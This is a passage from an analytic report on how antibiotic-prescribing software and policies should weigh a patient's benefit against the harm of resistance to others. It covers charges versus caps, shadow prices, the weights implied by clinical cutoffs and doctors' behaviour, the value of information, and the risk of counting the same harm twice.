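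Corbin, Sung and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection*, solved the same kind of problem with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation under fixed limits. If *φ_ij* is the predicted probability that option *j* will cover patient *i*, and *s_ij* is 1 when that patient gets that option and 0 otherwise, the program has to

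$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{i,j}\varphi_{ij}s_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_{ij}=1,\qquad \sum_i s_{ij}=K_j .$$

The first condition gives each patient exactly one option, and the second uses option *j* exactly *K_j* times, the number of times doctors used it. Corbin and colleagues applied this to the Boston specimens and to 770 seriously ill patients from two Californian emergency departments, with twelve options:

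| Who gets which drug | Coverage in California | Coverage in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Random allocation | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| Doctors | 84.3% | 88.1% |
| Linear programme | 85.9% | 90.4% |

In California, the improvement over doctors could be due to chance (P = 0.11). It was clear in Boston, but doctors there had done barely better than a random allocation of the same drugs. Having to prescribe each drug as often as doctors did, including trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, also limited the programme's coverage. Giving ciprofloxacin to a random third of Boston patients and nitrofurantoin to the rest would have reached about the same coverage without any prediction.

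Corbin and colleagues then gradually changed the totals to see how far they could cut a broad option before coverage fell to the doctors' level. In California they could replace 69% of prescriptions for vancomycin plus piperacillin-tazobactam with piperacillin-tazobactam alone. In Boston they could replace 93% of ciprofloxacin prescriptions with nitrofurantoin, but only 48% with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Like Boominathan and colleagues, they counted every uncovered infection equally, and they suggest that later work should give more weight to more dangerous infections.

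Their programme also needs the whole list of patients before it can assign a treatment to the first one. Corbin and colleagues point out that a solved allocation can still guide later decisions, and shadow prices are a simple way to use it. The hospital solves the problem for last year's patients, records the shadow price *λ_j* of each option, and gives every new patient the option with the highest *φ_ij* − *λ_j*. The totals will drift away from the quotas if this year's patients are different. Ribers and Ullrich measured the effect of such drift in their own study, where a rule with cutoffs set in advance cut prescribing by 7.42% but could have cut it by 9.57% if they had known which patients would come.

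### What an outbreak does to a cap

A shadow price can move sharply, as the invented clinic with 100 urinary patients a month and a cap of 30 broad courses shows. Suppose the patient who would benefit most from the broad drug would gain 0.0045 QALYs, and each subsequent patient would gain 0.0001 less than the last. The shadow price is then 0.0015 QALYs, as before.

If an outbreak doubles the number of patients without changing how their gains are distributed, the price doubles to 0.0030, because the thirty courses now go to the top 15% of patients instead of the top 30%. If the number of patients stays at 100 but a new strain resists the narrow drug and so adds 0.002 QALYs to every patient's gain from the broad one, the price rises to 0.0035.

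With a fixed charge of 0.0015 QALYs, the clinic would respond to the new strain by treating 50 patients with the broad drug. Whether that is better than staying at 30 depends on what the extra courses do to other people:

| Harm to others per extra broad course | Best number of courses | Loss with the fixed charge | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.0015 QALYs | 50 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Starts at 0.0015 and rises by 0.0003 with each course above 30 | 35 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

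Losses are measured in QALYs per month relative to the best number of courses. When the harm per course is constant, the charge produces the best number, while the cap withholds twenty worthwhile courses. When the harm climbs steeply, the charge allows fifteen courses too many and the cap withholds only five worthwhile ones.

### When a charge errs less than a cap

The economist Martin Weitzman found the general rule in 1974. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out the formula for factories, and for antibiotics it becomes

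$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{2b^2}\,(b-d).$$

Δ is the expected advantage of a fixed charge over a cap. The slope *b* is how quickly patients' gains fall from one patient to the next, *d* is how quickly the harm per course rises as use rises, and *σ*² is the variance of unexpected changes in patients' gains. A charge is better when *b* is larger than *d*, and a cap is better when *d* is larger. In the clinic *b* is 0.0001, while *d* is zero in the first row of the table and 0.0003 in the second.

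Uncertainty about the level of harm does not appear in the formula. If each course harms other people twice as much as the designer thought, the charge and the cap go wrong by the same amount, since neither responds to harm that nobody has noticed. For antibiotics, the level of harm is the main uncertainty, so a hospital cannot avoid the problem of pricing resistance by setting a quota. Uncertainty about harm does affect the choice when it is correlated with uncertainty about the benefit to patients. If an outbreak makes each course both more valuable to patients and more harmful to others, the best number of courses changes less than if only the benefit had risen, which favors the cap.

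Estimates of *d* differ in sign. The Irish elasticity of about 0.26 makes *d* negative, so a charge is clearly better. The Denver figure of 1.6 makes *d* positive, so a cap could be better if the rise is steep enough.

The choice between a charge and a cap also depends on the scale of the decision. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, explains that most economists prefer taxes to quotas for carbon emissions because the damage comes from the accumulated stock. One year's emissions hardly change that stock, so the damage per tonne stays nearly constant over the year. Twenty extra courses at one clinic hardly change a town's resistance either, which favors a charge for the clinic's software. A national government planning for decades could change the stock substantially. Karp and Hoel (2001) report that several studies of accumulating pollutants found that quotas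 do relatively better when damage rises more steeply, when the stock decays more slowly, and when the future counts for more. Resistance that takes a lifetime to fade would therefore strengthen the case for a national cap, as would the kind of tipping point that Chen and Fu modelled.

Hill also notes that Weitzman's result assumes known probabilities for the costs and damages. A hospital that doesn't know whether *d* is positive is unlikely to know those probabilities. The formula is still useful for working out which measurements would settle the choice between a charge and a cap, but making that choice by putting guesses into the formula would be overconfident.

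### Last-resort drugs and national targets

Hospitals have good reason to restrict antibiotics that work when others fail, but a monthly cap can allow unnecessary use in ordinary months and deny the drug to patients who need it in an outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital allows ten courses of a last-resort drug a month and usually has six patients who need it. In an ordinary month the cap doesn't bind and its shadow price is zero, so software would give the other four courses to patients who would do almost as well on something else. Then an outbreak brings twelve patients with bloodstream infections that no other drug can treat. If going without the drug adds ten percentage points to the risk of death, and each death prevented saves twenty healthy years, each patient would gain 2 QALYs from treatment. The shadow price rises from zero to 2 QALYs per course, and two patients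 go without the drug.

A charge of 0.1 QALYs per course would do better in both months, because it would stop the marginal use in the ordinary month and let all twelve patients have the drug in the outbreak. If every patient gained either 0.002 or 2 QALYs, the charge could be off by a factor of ten, at 0.01 or 1, without changing any decision. In practice, many patients have expected gains between those values because the doctor does not yet know what they have. A patient with a 5% chance of an infection that only this drug can treat has an expected gain of 0.1 QALYs, so the exact charge matters for her. A cap is still necessary if the pharmacy has only ten courses in stock.

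A national target for antibiotic use is a cap on a much larger scale. In 2017 the Danish government set a target of cutting total antibiotic prescribing by a third from 2016 to 2020. Ribers and Ullrich found that prescribing for suspected urinary infections could fall by 7.42% with just as many bacterial infections treated, so the shadow price of a target that small would be about zero. If the same cut were possible across all prescribing, it would meet less than a quarter of the Danish target. The rest would have to come from better tests, fewer infections, or patients going without a drug that would have helped them.

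A target for total use also treats all drugs alike, so a doctor who replaces a broad-spectrum course with a narrow-spectrum one gets no closer to meeting it. And a country can use better predictions for purposes other than cutting use. Ribers and Ullrich tested a second rule that kept the number of prescriptions constant but redirected them to patients at higher risk, which raised the number of bacterial infections treated by 6.38%. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a course does to other people, and setting a target for total use means choosing a rule without quantifying that harm.

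### Whether current systems state a weight

Few recent systems include an explicit penalty or cap for harm to others. Talianu, Fraser-Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*, reviewed 37 studies published between 2006 and 2025. Most cover systems that detect or predict infections, which their designers judge mainly on predictive accuracy. Among the few systems that help choose an antibiotic, TREAT includes an ecological cost, Boominathan and colleagues use the parameter ω, and Corbin and colleagues set a quota for each drug. Talianu and colleagues conclude that balancing the individual patient against resistance "has not been solved". They suggest judging systems on results such as deaths and new resistance, but note that hospitals seldom follow patients long enough to measure these.

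Other systems predict resistance and leave the trade-off to the doctor. Brintz, Madaras-Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales to support optimal empiric treatment*, used American veterans' records to study how earlier cultures and treatments affect the probability that a urinary infection is resistant. If the narrow drug has 80% coverage and the broad one 92%, the doctor still has to decide whether the extra 12 points justify the broad drug, and two doctors can decide differently without either stating how much weight they give to resistance. Software that relied only on the model in *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections* could count resistance in the patient's own later infections, but would still leave out harm to anyone else.

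Guidelines often imply a weight without stating it. Under one rule, for example, doctors should change the first drug for gonorrhoea once 5% of infections resist it. If the replacement always works, following this rule means giving up as much as five percentage points of coverage to protect the replacement, which corresponds to an ω of about 0.95. Software that follows the guideline will apply that weight even if its designers never calculated it.

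Language models could make the weight even harder to find. In the studies that Talianu and colleagues reviewed, such models read laboratory reports, worked out what bacterial genes do or helped predict sepsis, but none chose an antibiotic. A model that did would have learned from guidelines, textbooks and perhaps doctors' notes, which disagree about how sparingly to use broad drugs. It would have no separate number like ω that a hospital could inspect or change.

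A hospital could still estimate the implied weight by experiment. It could describe the same patient to the model repeatedly, lowering the narrow drug's coverage by one point each time, until the recommendation changed. If it changed at a coverage gap of 14 points, the implied ω would be about 0.88 for that patient. The hospital would need to repeat the test with different wording to see whether the answer was stable. It would also need to repeat it with more dangerous infections, where a good adviser should accept a much smaller gap.

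## Choosing a weight when the size of the harm is unknown

A hospital that wants to state its weight openly must choose from published estimates that differ by a factor of almost forty. In the national calculations, the harm is about $13 per course in the United States. In TREAT's control wards, the ecological cost of doctors' prescriptions averaged €499 per patient.

Comparing these figures requires converting money into health, at a rate that varies between countries. Chew, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the cost‐effectiveness of pulse oximetry in primary care management*, used Shrestha and colleagues' method to estimate that the resistance from one course of amoxicillin in Thailand costs $11.80. At $50,000 per QALY, that is 0.00024 QALYs. But the Thai threshold is $8,624 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. At that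 rate, $11.80 is worth 0.0014 years of healthy life, nearly six times as much.

The table treats a DALY as equal to a QALY and uses $50,000 per QALY for the United States, €50,000 for Europe, £20,000 for Britain and $8,624 for Thailand:

| Estimate | Price per course | In QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues, 21 pills, United States | $13 | 0.0003 |
| Elbasha, amoxicillin, United States | $35 | 0.0007 |
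| Chew and colleagues, amoxicillin, Thailand | $11.80 | 0.0014 |
| Kaier and Frank, five days of a hospital cephalosporin, Germany | €75 | 0.0015 |
| Oppong and colleagues, from a global forecast | £106 | 0.0053 |
| TREAT, per hospital patient | €499 | 0.0100 |

The drug and the setting probably explain much of the gap between $13 and €499. Kaier and Frank's €75 is almost nine times the $8.70 that Shrestha and colleagues calculated for an American course of cephalosporins, most of which people take outside hospital. The harms counted also affect the price, and the American figure roughly doubles when it covers both deaths and medical bills. If the German figure leaves out deaths, including them might double it to €150.

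TREAT's charge would still be more than three times as high, or nearly seven times if the German figure already includes deaths. Some patients take several antibiotics, and the charge also covers a patient's own later infections and a surcharge on last-resort drugs. How much each contributes is unknown, so a hospital can't correct the €499 by subtracting the parts it doesn't want.

### How large the harm would have to be

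A decision-maker can instead calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the decision, and then judge only whether the true harm is above or below that break-even price. For example, Chew and colleagues modelled the effect of supplying 32 rural Thai clinics with pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and measure oxygen in the blood. Nurses could then recognise severe chest infections more reliably and might give fewer antibiotics to children who only have colds.

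For children under five, the programme would cost $24,243 a year and prevent the loss of 2.0 DALYs, worth $17,248 at the Thai threshold. It therefore falls about $7,000 short of paying for itself, if we leave aside any savings from shorter hospital stays. But the model's figures imply that clinics would also prescribe about 938 fewer courses of amoxicillin a year, at $0.61 each. The break-even price of resistance is

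$$w^{*}=\frac{C-vH}{N}-c=\frac{24{,}243-17{,}248}{938}-0.61\approx \$6.85,$$

where *C* is the cost of the programme, *v* the value of a DALY, *H* the number of DALYs, *N* the number of courses avoided and *c* the price of a course. Nobody has to decide between $11.80, $35 and £106 to use this result, because all three are above $7. Only the bottom of Michaelidis and colleagues' range, $3, would change the answer.

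The break-even price is also uncertain. Chew and colleagues assumed that oximeters would halve needless prescribing, a figure they took from a study in Malawi in which staff also received training. If prescribing fell by only a quarter, the break-even price would rise to about $14, above the $11.80 estimate.

In their full model, the oximeters save money even if resistance costs nothing, because children spend less time in hospital. The size of those savings is doubtful, because the reported savings for young children are larger in a scenario with fewer assumed benefits ($18,906) than in the main analysis ($12,757).

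A health service that makes many of these decisions will do better by comparing the break-even price with the average harm than by asking whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed that price. The second test can give the wrong answer when there is a small chance of very large harm. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that resistance costs $5 per course and a 20% chance that it costs $100. The harm is probably below the break-even price of $7, but its average is $24.

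### What a cutoff implies

Doctors and hospitals already use cutoffs that balance the patient's interests against everyone else's, and simple algebra can convert a cutoff into a weight on harm to others. Oonsivilai, Mo and colleagues (2018), in *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing*, studied 243 children with bloodstream infections at a hospital in Siem Reap, Cambodia. Their software used 35 facts about each child, such as age, body weight and time since admission, to predict whether the infection would resist ceftriaxone, the hospital's usual first drug. If the predicted probability of resistance was above a chosen cutoff, the software would recommend a second-line drug instead, typically a carbapenem.

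In a test on 48 children whose records were not used to train the software, a cutoff of 0.21 identified all 15 children with resistant infections. However, 14 of the 33 children whom ceftriaxone would have treated would also have received the second-line drug.

To find the weight this implies, let *p* be the probability that ceftriaxone will fail, *L* the health a child with a resistant infection loses by starting on it, and *w* the harm to other people from a second-line course. Assume that the second-line drug always works. Giving it straight away costs other people *w*. Giving ceftriaxone first costs the child *pL* on average. If a share *s* of the children with resistant infections switch to the second-line drug once the laboratory reports, other people lose *spw* as well. At the cutoff *p*\* the two options are equally good, so

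$$w=p^{*}L+s\,p^{*}w\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{w}{L}=\frac{p^{*}}{1-s\,p^{*}}.$$

If no child switches, every second-line course counts as an extra harm and the implied weight is 0.21*L*. If every child with a resistant infection switches, those children take the second-line drug anyway, so only the unnecessary courses count and the weight is (0.21/0.79)*L*, or about 0.27*L*. Laboratory results typically take three or four days, and most children who survive that long on a failing drug would presumably switch, so 0.27*L* is probably closer. It is slightly too high, because a child who switches late may take fewer days of the second-line drug.

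The two assumptions give nearly the same weight at low cutoffs. If a hospital reserves broad-spectrum drugs for patients with at least a 10% risk of resistance, its implied weight is 0.10*L* under one assumption and 0.11*L* under the other.

Whether that is a high or a low weight depends on *L*. In the report's invented examples, a wrong first drug loses the patient about 0.011 QALYs in a bladder infection and 2 QALYs in a bloodstream infection. A 10% cutoff therefore implies a harm to others of about 0.001 QALYs per course for the bladder infection and 0.2 for the bloodstream infection, although the same drug would do roughly the same harm to others in both. A hospital that uses one cutoff for every infection is giving the harm from resistance a different weight in each.

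Oonsivilai and colleagues considered the cost of future resistance too difficult to estimate directly, so they used a willingness to pay to avoid one unnecessary carbapenem course. They found that a cutoff of 0.21 gives the lowest total loss from both kinds of error when that willingness to pay is $200. This is about sixteen times the $12.80 per course that Shrestha and colleagues estimated for carbapenems in Thailand, an estimate that leaves out the loss of a last-line drug.

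The $200 does not fit the algebra well. If it were 0.27*L*, a child with a resistant bloodstream infection would lose only about $750 worth of health by starting on the wrong drug, which is far too little if the mistake is sometimes fatal. This may be partly because 0.21 is not a true probability. Oonsivilai and colleagues found that the software's low predictions were too low and its high ones too high, and standard corrections did not fix this. If 28% of the children with a prediction of 0.21 had resistant infections, the implied weight would be 0.28*L* or 0.39*L*.

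The test results give a rougher answer that does not depend on the predicted probabilities. Giving all 48 children the second-line drug would have been worse than using the cutoff at any positive weight, because it adds 19 unnecessary courses and catches no more resistant infections. Giving all of them ceftriaxone first would have avoided 29 second-line courses but left 15 children on a drug that did not work. The cutoff is better than ceftriaxone for everyone as long as *w* is below 15/29, or 0.52*L*, if every second-line course counts, and up to 1.07*L* if only the 14 unnecessary courses count. The cutoff is reasonable for a very wide range of weights, so choosing it is little evidence of which weight is right. With only 15 resistant infections in the test, the software's true detection rate could be as low as 78%.

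### What doctors' prescriptions reveal

Danish general practitioners face a similar decision when they suspect a urinary infection. Waiting about three days for the laboratory result leaves patients with a bacterial infection suffering, but prescribing at once means some patients take an antibiotic for nothing. Ribers and Ullrich (2023), in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, used 36,972 such consultations at 175 clinics to estimate how doctors make this trade-off. In their model, a doctor prescribes when the probability of a bacterial infection exceeds β, the social cost of a prescription divided by the benefit of treating a bacterial infection at once.

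A clinic can prescribe too many antibiotics because its doctors worry little about resistance or because they cannot tell which patients have bacterial infections. To distinguish these causes, Ribers and Ullrich compared how often doctors prescribed to patients who turned out to have a bacterial infection and to those who did not. The average clinic prescribed immediately to 60% of the first group and 26% of the second. Doctors who are better at diagnosis have a wider gap between the two rates, while doctors with a higher β prescribe less often to both groups.

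The average β was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between clinics. To compare this with the prices per course, we need to know how much health patients lose by waiting for treatment. Ribers and Ullrich cite an estimate that the delay means six days of symptoms. If the symptoms reduce quality of life by a quarter (an invented figure), patients lose 0.0041 QALYs, and 43% of that is 0.0018 QALYs, or about $90. Danish doctors thus behave roughly as if a course did seven times as much harm as the American estimate of $13.

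Even this figure depends on what happens to patients who wait, since many of them get an antibiotic once the result arrives. Ribers and Ullrich show that counting these later prescriptions changes what β means but none of their predictions, and their correction is the same as the formula for the Cambodian cutoff. If 76% of untreated patients still have symptoms when the result comes back, as in one study they cite, and all of them then get an antibiotic, the implied weight rises from 0.43 to 0.64.

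Ribers and Ullrich describe β as combining how harmful a doctor believes resistance to be with how much the doctor cares about it, so it doesn't measure what resistance actually does to other people. Worry about side effects or pressure from patients could also change it. Two clinics in the Copenhagen region share many of the same bacteria, so a course of antibiotics probably does about the same harm to others whichever clinic prescribes it. Yet a patient with a 40% chance of infection would get a prescription at a clinic with a β of 0.33 and have to wait at one with a β of 0.53.

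Medical Xpress (2024) describes Danish research by Shan Huang and Ullrich, who attribute 49% of the variation in antibiotic use, and 83% for second-line drugs, to doctors' own prescribing habits. They found no evidence that heavier prescribing was associated with better care or fewer adverse outcomes. If habit explains most of the variation in the use of second-line drugs, doctors' choices are an especially poor guide to how much those drugs harm others.

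The estimate also depends on the model. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, put the average at 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The consultations came from the same two years and, it seems, mostly the same clinics. For the later version, the researchers assumed that doctors know what mix of patients their own clinic sees, and changed how they represented the information from an examination. The estimate of doctors' concern for strangers fell by almost a quarter, although their behaviour had not changed.

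A hospital could still use an average like 0.43 as a starting point, because software using it would treat similar patients alike and produce results that most local doctors would find familiar. But the software would also copy any error that doctors share.

### Changes that help at any weight

Some changes to prescribing are improvements whatever the harm to others turns out to be. Ribers and Ullrich simulated several, using a program that predicts the risk of bacterial infection from patients' records. The results for two of them changed considerably between the versions of their paper:

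| Change | Prescriptions, 2020 | Infections treated at once, 2020 | Prescriptions, 2023 | Infections treated at once, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show doctors the predictions | −25.4% | −13.1% | +3.5% | +8.3% |
| Raise doctors' β only | −25.4% | −20.4% | −8.1% | −5.7% |
| Show predictions and raise β | not tried | not tried | −8.1% | 0 |
| Move prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients | −10.0% | 0 | −8.9% | 0 |

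Predictions alone cut prescribing by a quarter in the 2020 version but increased it slightly in the 2023 version. Better information can have either effect. If ten patients all seem to have a 38% chance of infection, a doctor with a β of 0.43 treats none of them. If predictions then show that four have a 65% chance and six have a 20% chance, the doctor will treat the four. If all ten had seemed to have a 50% chance, the doctor would have treated all of them, and better information could only have reduced prescribing.

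Moving prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients gave much steadier results. The estimated reduction was 7.42% in Ribers and Ullrich's 2019 study, 10.0% in 2020 and 8.9% in 2023. The results are steadier, as one would hope, because this calculation does not require the estimate of β used for the results that changed sign.

The 2023 percentages correspond to numbers of patients, so we can calculate each change's total benefit at any weight. If a change leads to Δ*T* more infections treated at once and Δ*D* more prescriptions, its benefit is

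$$\Delta T-\beta\,\Delta D,$$

where β is now the true harm of a prescription instead of the doctors' own weight. The unit is the benefit of treating one bacterial infection at once:

| Change | Harm of 0.1 | Harm of 0.43 | Harm of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show doctors the predictions | 670 | 510 | 320 |
| Raise doctors' β only | −380 | about 0 | 430 |
| Show predictions and raise β | 120 | 500 | 930 |
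| Move prescriptions to high-risk patients | 130 | 550 | 1,020 |

Showing doctors the predictions helps at every weight from 0 to 1, even though it increases antibiotic use. About 720 more infections are treated immediately, with about 500 more prescriptions, because doctors also stop treating some people who have no infection. A government that judged the change by whether it reduced prescribing would reject it. Raising β without better information is the only one of the four changes that can do harm overall, and it does so if the true harm is below about 0.43.

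A hospital that doesn't know the size of the harm can therefore rule out raising β alone, at least until its doctors have better information. It still can't rank the other three. Moving prescriptions is better than showing predictions if the true harm is above about 0.41, and worse if it is below.

There are also practical reasons to be careful about moving prescriptions. The calculation assumes that doctors always follow the program, and a sizeable share of clinics would be worse off by their own standards. Ribers and Ullrich (2024), in *Complementarities between Algorithmic and Human Decision-making*, found that full automation did not improve on doctors' decisions, because doctors learn things from the patient that the records do not contain. Leaving some decisions to doctors worked better. The simulations in which doctors see the predictions depend on an equally optimistic assumption,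 that doctors combine the program's prediction with their own examination without error.

All of these results come from patients whose urine the doctor sent to a laboratory, about a third of those with a urinary complaint. They also concern only whether to prescribe at once. Choosing between a broad and a narrow drug requires different predictions, and improvements that hold at any weight may be harder to find for that choice.

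### Paying to find out

Once a hospital has made those improvements, better information about the harm may be worth paying for. Its value depends on whether it could change a decision. For the choice between a broad and a narrow drug, the value per patient of learning the exact harm is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\max(0,\,b-w)\big]-\max\big(0,\,b-\mathrm{E}[w]\big),$$

where *b* is the patient's gain from the broad drug, *w* is the extra harm it does to others, and E means the average over the values that *w* might have. The first term is the expected benefit of choosing after learning *w*, and the second is the benefit of choosing now.

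In the urinary infection example, *b* is 0.0013 QALYs. Suppose that *w* is equally likely to be 0.0002, 0.001 or 0.006 QALYs. The average is 0.0024, which exceeds *b*, so for now the narrow drug is the better choice. But in two of the three cases the broad drug would be better, by 0.0011 and 0.0003 QALYs, so knowing the true value of *w* is worth about 0.0005 QALYs per patient. At $50,000 per QALY, that comes to about $23,000 a year for a clinic with a thousand such patients, which would not pay for much research, and about $23 million a year for a country with a million.

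For the patient with a bloodstream infection, *b* is 0.24 QALYs and none of the three values would change the decision, so a more exact estimate of the harm would be of no use in her case. Research on the harm from resistance is therefore most useful for common, mild infections, where the harm to others is about as large as the patient's benefit.

Studies can change the best choice even though they never reveal the harm exactly. For example, prescribing might fall in one region while resistance hardly changes. If that result is six times as likely with a harm of 0.0002 QALYs as with 0.006, and three times as likely with 0.001 as with 0.006, the probabilities change from a third each to 60% for 0.0002, 30% for 0.001 and 10% for 0.006. The average harm falls to about 0.001 QALYs, and the broad drug becomes the better choice. More than half of that average comes from the 10% chance of the highest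 value, so a study that ruled out very large harms would be more useful than one that refined the estimates of small harms.

Routine surveillance mostly records how common resistance is, not how much one more course adds to it. If a hospital finds that ciprofloxacin fails more often than last year, it should lower that drug's predicted coverage straight away. It should change the penalty weight only if it has evidence that the effect of one more course has changed, which usually takes years to collect.

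Using the same weight everywhere would make such evidence harder to get, because there would be no regions with a different weight for comparison. A health service could instead start by randomly assigning a higher weight to some regions and a lower weight to others, both within the range that experts find plausible. Suppose antibiotic use then differs by 20% between the two groups, in a setting where 10% of infections are resistant. At the elasticity of 1.6 implied by the Denver data, resistance would eventually differ by about three percentage points, and detecting this would take about 1,600 laboratory cultures per group. At the Irish elasticity of 0.26, the difference would be half a point, and detecting it would take about 56,000 cultures per group.

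Those numbers don't account for other differences between regions, so a real trial would need several regions in each group and more cultures. A national laboratory system could still supply enough, since Yelin and colleagues had more than 700,000 positive cultures from one Israeli health fund. Patients in different regions would sometimes get different drugs for the same infection during the trial, as patients at different Danish clinics already do.

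## Counting the same harm twice

A hospital can estimate the harm from resistance correctly and still give it too much weight if two parts of its software's objective include it. In the urinary infection example, the patient gains 0.0013 QALYs from the broad drug. If that drug does 0.0008 QALYs of extra harm to others, it is the better choice. Counting the harm twice raises the total to 0.0016 QALYs, which is more than the patient gains, so the software recommends the narrow drug instead.

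Double counting is an easy mistake to make because different people supply the numbers. A microbiologist may supply the cost of resistance and an accountant the cost of a hospital bed, without either knowing what the other has included.

### How a harm gets in twice

Suppose a designer subtracts the patient's own risk of a later resistant infection from *B(a)*, then takes the price of resistance from a national total that includes harm to people who took the antibiotic. This counts the patient's risk twice. If that price is 0.0010 QALYs per course and a fifth of the national harm falls on the people treated, the external price, which covers only harm to others, is 0.0008 QALYs.

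Hospital costs can be counted both as money and as lost health. A resistant infection that keeps someone in hospital for five extra days at £400 a day costs £2,000. At £20,000 per QALY, that displaces other care worth 0.1 QALYs. If the price of resistance already includes the £2,000, a separate charge for displaced care has to leave it out. Charging for the five bed-days as well would count much of the £2,000 a third time, because the £400 a day pays for the bed.

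A clinic can use both a charge and a fixed cap without counting the same harm twice. In the invented clinic with a cap of 30 broad courses, a charge of 0.0015 QALYs selects the same 30 patients as the cap, so using both has the same effect as using either. The harm is counted twice when someone applies a second restriction for the same harm to a score that already includes the charge. If the software subtracts 0.0015 QALYs from each patient's benefit and a pharmacist, also to limit resistance, approves only patients whose remaining benefit is above 0.0015, a patient has to gain more than 0.0030 QALYs to get the drug. Only 15 patients do, and the clinic loses 0.012 QALYs a month compared with treating 30.

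Doctors who already limit their prescribing can have the same effect as the pharmacist. On average, Danish doctors in the study of urinary infections prescribed when the probability of a bacterial infection was above about 0.43. If software subtracts 0.43 from the probability and shows the result as the benefit of treatment, a doctor who still requires 0.43 will treat only patients whose probability is above 0.86. Showing the patient's benefit and the amount subtracted for resistance separately would let the doctor see that the software has already accounted for it.

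### A certain overlap and a possible one

Resistance can lower a learning agent's reward twice, once through the agent's own later treatment failures and again through a direct penalty. In Lee and Blumberg's prescribing simulator, rising resistance makes more treatments fail, which lowers the agent's individual rewards, and it also lowers the community term.

Suppose that every patient has a bacterial infection and takes the drug, that a cure scores 1, and that each percentage point of resistance takes 0.01 off the community score. An extra point of resistance then costs 0.01 cures per patient through failed treatments. With the community term included, the agent acts as if the cost were

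$$0.01+0.01\,\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}=\frac{0.01}{1-\lambda}.$$

That is 25% more than the true cost at λ = 0.2, twice the true cost at 0.5 and ten times the true cost at 0.9. Because the simulator's single prescriber treats everybody, the overlap is certain for any λ between 0 and 1 if the agent gives weight to later rewards. The developers set λ to zero in their own experiments, so there was no overlap.

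The community term would be useful if the agent's rewards left out part of the harm. Lee and Blumberg plan a version with several communities, in which patients carry resistant infections from one to another and each agent sees only local data. Each agent would then need a penalty only for the resistance it exports.

The advice system TREAT may count some harms twice. Its ecological cost includes resistance in the patient's later infections. This does not duplicate anything on the benefit side, which covers only survival to 30 days and length of stay, but it could duplicate the charge for the drug's lost effectiveness in her hospital department if she catches her next infection there. The surcharge on last-resort drugs could also overlap with that charge. If a hospital also requires approval for last-resort drugs, it should check whether the approval rule and the surcharge have the same purpose.

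### Deaths attributable to resistance and deaths associated with it

Choosing the wrong count of deaths can multiply a price by four or five. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were associated with resistance, including 1.14 million attributable to it. A death is attributable to resistance if the patient would have survived the same infection had the bacteria been susceptible. It is associated with resistance if the patient had a resistant infection and would have survived with no infection.

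If 28 of 100 patients with resistant bloodstream infections die, and 21 of those 28 would also have died of a susceptible infection, then 28 deaths are associated with resistance and 7 are attributable to it. A vaccine that prevented the infections would prevent all 28 deaths, but a drug that made resistant infections as treatable as susceptible ones would prevent only 7. De Kraker and Lipsitch (2021), in *Burden of Antimicrobial Resistance*, recommend estimating both numbers and using them to judge how much harm each kind of intervention could prevent.

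The next table spreads different counts over the 8 billion courses a year that Oppong and colleagues used, assuming ten healthy years lost per death:

| Deaths used for the price | QALYs per course |
|---|---|
| Attributable, 1.14 million | 0.0014 |
| Associated, 4.71 million | 0.0059 |
| Both added together, 5.85 million | 0.0073 |

Adding the two figures is always wrong, because the larger includes the smaller. This may have happened in *Evaluating novel antimicrobials within EU joint clinical assessments* (Macfarlane, Bray and colleagues, 2026), a report that the drug company GSK paid for. It cites Naghavi and colleagues for 5.8 million deaths "related to" resistance in 2021. Most likely, someone added 1.14 million to a total that already included it.

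The same death can also be counted under more than one drug. If a patient dies of an infection that resists both cephalosporins and quinolones, her death is included in the associated deaths for each. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) avoids this for attributable deaths by dividing each death between the drugs in proportion to the extra risk of death from resistance to each one. If resistance to one drug raises the risk by 60% and resistance to the other by 20%, the first drug gets three-quarters of the death. The study therefore recommends using attributable deaths to compare individual drugs.

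Even a count of attributable deaths overstates what a change in prescribing could achieve. Singer, Gleason and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use and resistance in 114 countries. They estimated that 10% lower use would be associated with 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year, or about 3.3% of the total. Divided among the 800 million courses avoided, that is 0.0005 QALYs per course, a third of the average. The figure would be about 0.0003 if resistance responded half as strongly to use, and about 0.0009 if it responded twice as strongly. These estimates rest on associations across countries, adjusted for income and health conditions, so they do not prove that cutting use would save that many lives.

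A designer who starts from the 38,000 should not then multiply by 0.37, the correlation coefficient that Shrestha and colleagues used. Singer and colleagues have already allowed for the weak response of resistance to antibiotic use, so multiplying would correct for it twice.

### One row for each path

A designer can find most overlaps by listing every way the decision could harm someone's health, with one row for each. Each row records who is harmed and how. The designer then counts each harm once, as part of the patient's own benefit, in a price or under a cap.

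The table below does this for the urinary patient, who now lives in a nursing home that limits broad-spectrum courses to protect its residents. The software enforces the limit by charging its shadow price. All the values are invented, and they compare the broad drug with the narrow one, in QALYs:

| Path from the broad drug to health | Where it belongs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is more likely to recover | Patient's own benefit | +0.0013 | +0.0013 |
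| Her next infection resists treatment | Patient's own benefit | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |
| People outside the home fall ill with resistant infections | Price of resistance | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |
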